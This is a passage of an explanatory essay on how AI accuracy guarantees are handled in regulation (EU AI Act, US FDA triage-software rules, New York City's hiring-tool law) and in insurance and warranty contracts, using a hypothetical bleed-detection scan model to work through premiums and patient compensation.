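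The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. The scan vendor's duties could still shrink before then, because the regulation lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. The high-risk rules mostly don't apply to systems sold before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, so a hospital that buys the scan model today can't rely on Article 15.

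### US medical-device review

Section 892.2080 of the US medical device regulations covers software that sorts radiology images by urgency. The maker must test the software under a protocol written in advance and show that it gets urgent images read sooner. The test set must include enough cases from important subgroups, such as different scanners or disease stages, to give reasonably precise results for each. The label must report the software's accuracy with its statistical uncertainty, for example as confidence intervals.

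This rule is far more specific than the AI Act. It would require the vendor with one miss in 33 scans to print the wide interval next to the 97%. But like the AI Act, it sets no minimum accuracy, and it applies to only one narrow product type.

Since 2022, US law has also let a maker obtain approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

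1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining the scan model on images from a new scanner.
2. A protocol that fixes the data, the tests and the pass marks for the new version.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The plan allows the maker to release a new version without another submission only if the plan includes the change and the version meets the pass marks. This arrangement is useful for a guarantee because a regulator has agreed to a numerical test before anyone has seen the result. The hospital still has to find out which version it is running and whether the old miss rate applies to that version.

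Monitoring is the weaker part. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. But if a model is labeled as catching 95% of bleeds, one missed bleed is arguably normal performance, and individual reports would not reveal that the miss rate had doubled. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that makers include a plan for monitoring performance in use, but such guidance is a recommendation that a hospital cannot enforce.

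### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, goes further than either regime in one respect. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the audit online. The employer must also notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer may keep using the tool whatever the ratio. It also doesn't require a confidence interval, even though with 50 men and 50 women, a gap of ten percentage points or more would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, and picking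 at random would also give a ratio close to 1 in a large sample.

Compliance appears to have been poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the other employers may have been within the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies and needn't publish the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

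A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and operators misdirected three quarters of them.

Set against the six elements of a usable guarantee, the three regimes look like this:

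| Element | EU AI Act | US rule for triage software | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Provider chooses and declares it | Accuracy and effect on reading time | Impact ratio by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| Limit | Provider's own threshold | None in the rule | None |
| Population | Intended purpose, with groups "when appropriate" | Test population, with subgroup results | Applicants in the audit data |
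| Confidence | Not required | Statistical uncertainty on the label | Not required |
| Version | Planned changes declared | Cleared version, plus changes in an approved plan | The audited tool |
| Expiry | None, though the provider states a lifetime | None | One year |

### The dispute over numerical thresholds

Laws, standards and insurance contracts all leave someone else to set the acceptable failure rate, and researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. deVadoss, Levy and Perl think it is, and Levy and Perl propose a two-stage certificate that starts with a public authority setting the rate. All three argue that process documents make no claim a test could refute. A file proving that a vendor has a risk-management procedure remains accurate however many bleeds the vendor's system misses.

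Defenders of the process approach can reply that Article 9 already requires the provider to set thresholds, and that a hospital can test the accuracy declared under Article 15. They can also argue that a process covers hazards nobody has measured. A decent hazard analysis might have revealed Waymo's problem with stopped school buses, which could not be seen in its injury rate.

Their own objection to legal limits is that a number looks more exact than it is. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, identifies the wide range of techniques and uses the Act covers as a central difficulty. Even within one use, the percentage depends on how results are averaged, as in the earlier nodule example. If the law required 5%, vendors could look for the averaging method and test set that gave 5%.

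A numerical limit can also involve a value judgment, even though it looks like a purely technical decision once it is in a standard. For example, a 5% miss limit for scans trades patients' safety against radiologists' time. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue in their 2024 article *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that deciding which risks are acceptable depends on values and context, and needs guidance from regulators and input from the people affected.

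Supporters of thresholds have a strong answer to this. Without a public limit, the vendor makes the trade-off when it sets the factory threshold, and patients never hear of it. To address false precision, supporters can require a defined measure, an independent sample and an upper bound instead of a bare percentage.

The disagreement seems to depend mostly on whether anyone can establish the right answer. For urgent scans, experts usually can. A regulator could require triage software to miss a smaller share of bleeds than the radiologists who first read the Stockholm scans, who missed 13.6%. Two of the three products would clearly fail. The best one missed 17 of 176, or 9.7%, but even this wouldn't show at 95% confidence that it meets the requirement, because a product with a true miss rate of 13.6% would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The regulator would have to require a larger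 test, and small vendors would object to the cost, with some justification.

A legal accuracy limit makes much less sense for hiring. Employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so the limit would depend on a guess about the right answer. The most a general law can usefully require is probably publication of the measure, the sample and the uncertainty, with numerical limits reserved for narrow uses like scan triage.

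### Service agreements and performance warranties

A hospital that wants a guaranteed level of performance from an AI system currently has to write it into the contract. Ordinary software agreements promise availability, and the usual remedy is a credit against the next bill. A model that looks for bleeds on scans could be online 99.9% of the time and miss every bleed without breaching such a promise. Agreements also commonly disclaim accuracy and cap the vendor's liability. For example, OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 offered the service "as is" and limited liability to the greater of $100 or the previous twelve months' fees.

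A performance warranty fills this gap, and an insurer may stand behind it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, sells this cover under the name aiSure. According to Prosiegel (2023), in *Insuring AI*, a presentation by the company's lead underwriter for AI risks in North America, it has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began offering a version with up to €15 million of cover, as Mixides (2026) reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. The cover has these main parts:

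- **Trigger:** The policy pays when the system misses an accuracy target agreed beforehand. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the trigger rests on performance guarantees between the AI provider and its customer.
- **Measurement:** The parties choose the measure for each contract. Munich Re's page for companies that insure their own models promises cover for the performance indicators that matter most to the client, and gives the example of a bank that wants a model to value houses in place of human valuers.
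- **Payout:** A provider can indemnify its clients for financial losses or legal liabilities directly related to AI errors. Munich Re's answers to frequent questions add that the cover requires no legal liability, so a client needn't first prove that somebody was at fault.
- **Outside the cover:** Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment stay with existing cyber and professional policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

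Armilla, a Canadian company, arranges insurance that pays when a model performs worse than it did at first. Insurers at Lloyd's of London underwrite the policies. In 2025 the Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy would protect the hospital if its scan model deteriorated, but it would pay nothing if the model missed 15% of bleeds on the first day and continued to miss 15%.

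The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard, AIUC-1, and an audit against that standard. Systems that do better in the audit should be cheaper to insure. This gives the insurer a financial reason to want an accurate audit, although a company that writes the standard and sells the policy also gains when more customers pass.

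### What it would cost to insure the scan model

Suppose the vendor promises to pay the hospital €500,000 if the model misses more than 25 of the next 500 urgent scans. This promise only roughly matches the 5% guarantee, which limits the underlying miss rate rather than the number of misses in one year. A model with a true miss rate of exactly 5% meets the guarantee but would still miss more than 25 scans in about 45% of years. A model with a true miss rate of 6% violates the guarantee, but the hospital would receive nothing in about one year out of five.

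The fair premium, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit, is the payout times the chance of paying:

$$\text{fair premium}=500{,}000\times \Pr(\text{more than 25 misses in 500 scans}).$$

In the invented test from earlier, the model missed 11 of 400 urgent scans, or 2.75%. If the insurer somehow knew that the true rate was exactly 2.75%, the chance of paying would be tiny. But 11 misses in 400 are also compatible with a rate of 4% or even 5%. The insurer therefore has to weigh every possible rate by how well it fits the test. (The calculation uses a beta distribution with an average of 2.75%.)

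| What the insurer knows | Chance of paying | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| The true miss rate is exactly 2.75% | 0.18% | €900 |
| The model missed 11 of 400 scans | 2.9% | €14,300 |
| The model missed 110 of 4,000 scans | 0.32% | €1,600 |

The average miss rate is the same in every row, so uncertainty alone makes the premium sixteen times higher after the smaller test. The larger test removes almost all of that increase. One hospital is unlikely to pay radiologists to label another 3,600 urgent scans to save €12,700 a year, but a vendor with 50 similar customers might, since the savings would total about €635,000 a year.

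The insurer also risks many claims at once because all 50 hospitals use the same model, whereas house fires in different cities are nearly independent. After the 400-scan test, there is about a 1% chance that the model's true miss rate is above 5%. If it is, roughly half the hospitals or more would claim in the same year, costing the insurer at least about €11 million. The insurer needs to hold capital for such a year, and it charges the hospitals for this.

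A larger test also can't remove the risk that conditions change. If there is a 5% chance that new scanners push the miss rate to 10% for the whole year, the fair premium goes up by almost €25,000, which is more than the uncertainty from the small test adds. The insurer could exclude scanner changes to keep the premium down, but the hospital would then carry the risk it most needed to insure.

The hospital has the diagnoses needed to count the misses, but it receives €500,000 if the count reaches 26, while the vendor benefits from a lower count. One disputed scan could decide the whole payment, so the contract should either name an independent panel to do the counting or set a smaller payment for each excess miss.

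### Exclusions and thin loss data

Other insurers have moved away from covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These probably wouldn't affect a model that only flags scans. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which would rule out coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy interventions to help the United States build a robust market for AI insurance.

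Many older policies don't mention AI. The insurer Chubb calls the result "silent AI" risk, where the parties argue after a loss about which policy covers it and whether an exclusion applies. One missed bleed could lead to claims under both the hospital's malpractice policy and the vendor's technology policy, with each insurer arguing that the other should pay. Policy wordings also vary considerably across the market, according to Chubb's guide for risk managers.

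Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and for AI there are few to use. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which organisations that only deploy AI, such as hospitals, rarely appear. The shortage of claims might mean that deployed systems do little harm, but it could equally mean that victims don't know an AI system was involved, or that cases haven't reached court. Insurers can't tell which, so a cautious one will charge as though the harm is greater than past claims indicate.

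A car insurer can use millions of claims to set prices without examining each car's brakes. The scan model's insurer has almost nothing to use except the audit, so test results are unusually valuable and an auditor's mistake would directly affect the price.

### Why the money may not reach the patient

The warranty pays the hospital €500,000 if the model misses 26 bleeds, even if radiologists catch them all in time and no patient is harmed. It pays nothing if the model misses ten bleeds and one patient dies.

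Some of the money can reach patients through the part of Munich Re's cover that includes a client's legal liabilities, but only after the patient wins a claim or settlement against the hospital. Chubb's guide warns that organisations may be blamed for harmful outputs because they authorised and relied on the system, even where the vendor contributed to the failure. That helps a patient who needs somebody to sue, but the patient must still prove that the failure caused the harm. If a scan waited in the normal queue, the patient would usually have to show that an earlier reading would have changed the outcome, which is often uncertain with a severe bleed.

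The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give European patients a more direct route to compensation. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 onwards. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. The declared accuracy may work against the patient. If the instructions state that the model misses up to 5% of urgent scans and it misses 4%, the vendor will argue that it performed as anyone was entitled to expect. A court might disagree, particularly if ten of the misses were small, shallow bleeds and the instructions gave only the overall figure.

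All of these routes require the patient to know that the software missed the bleed. The hospital would identify each case when it counts misses for the warranty. When it signs the contract, the hospital could commit to telling those patients, and could set aside part of any payout for the ones whose treatment came too late.
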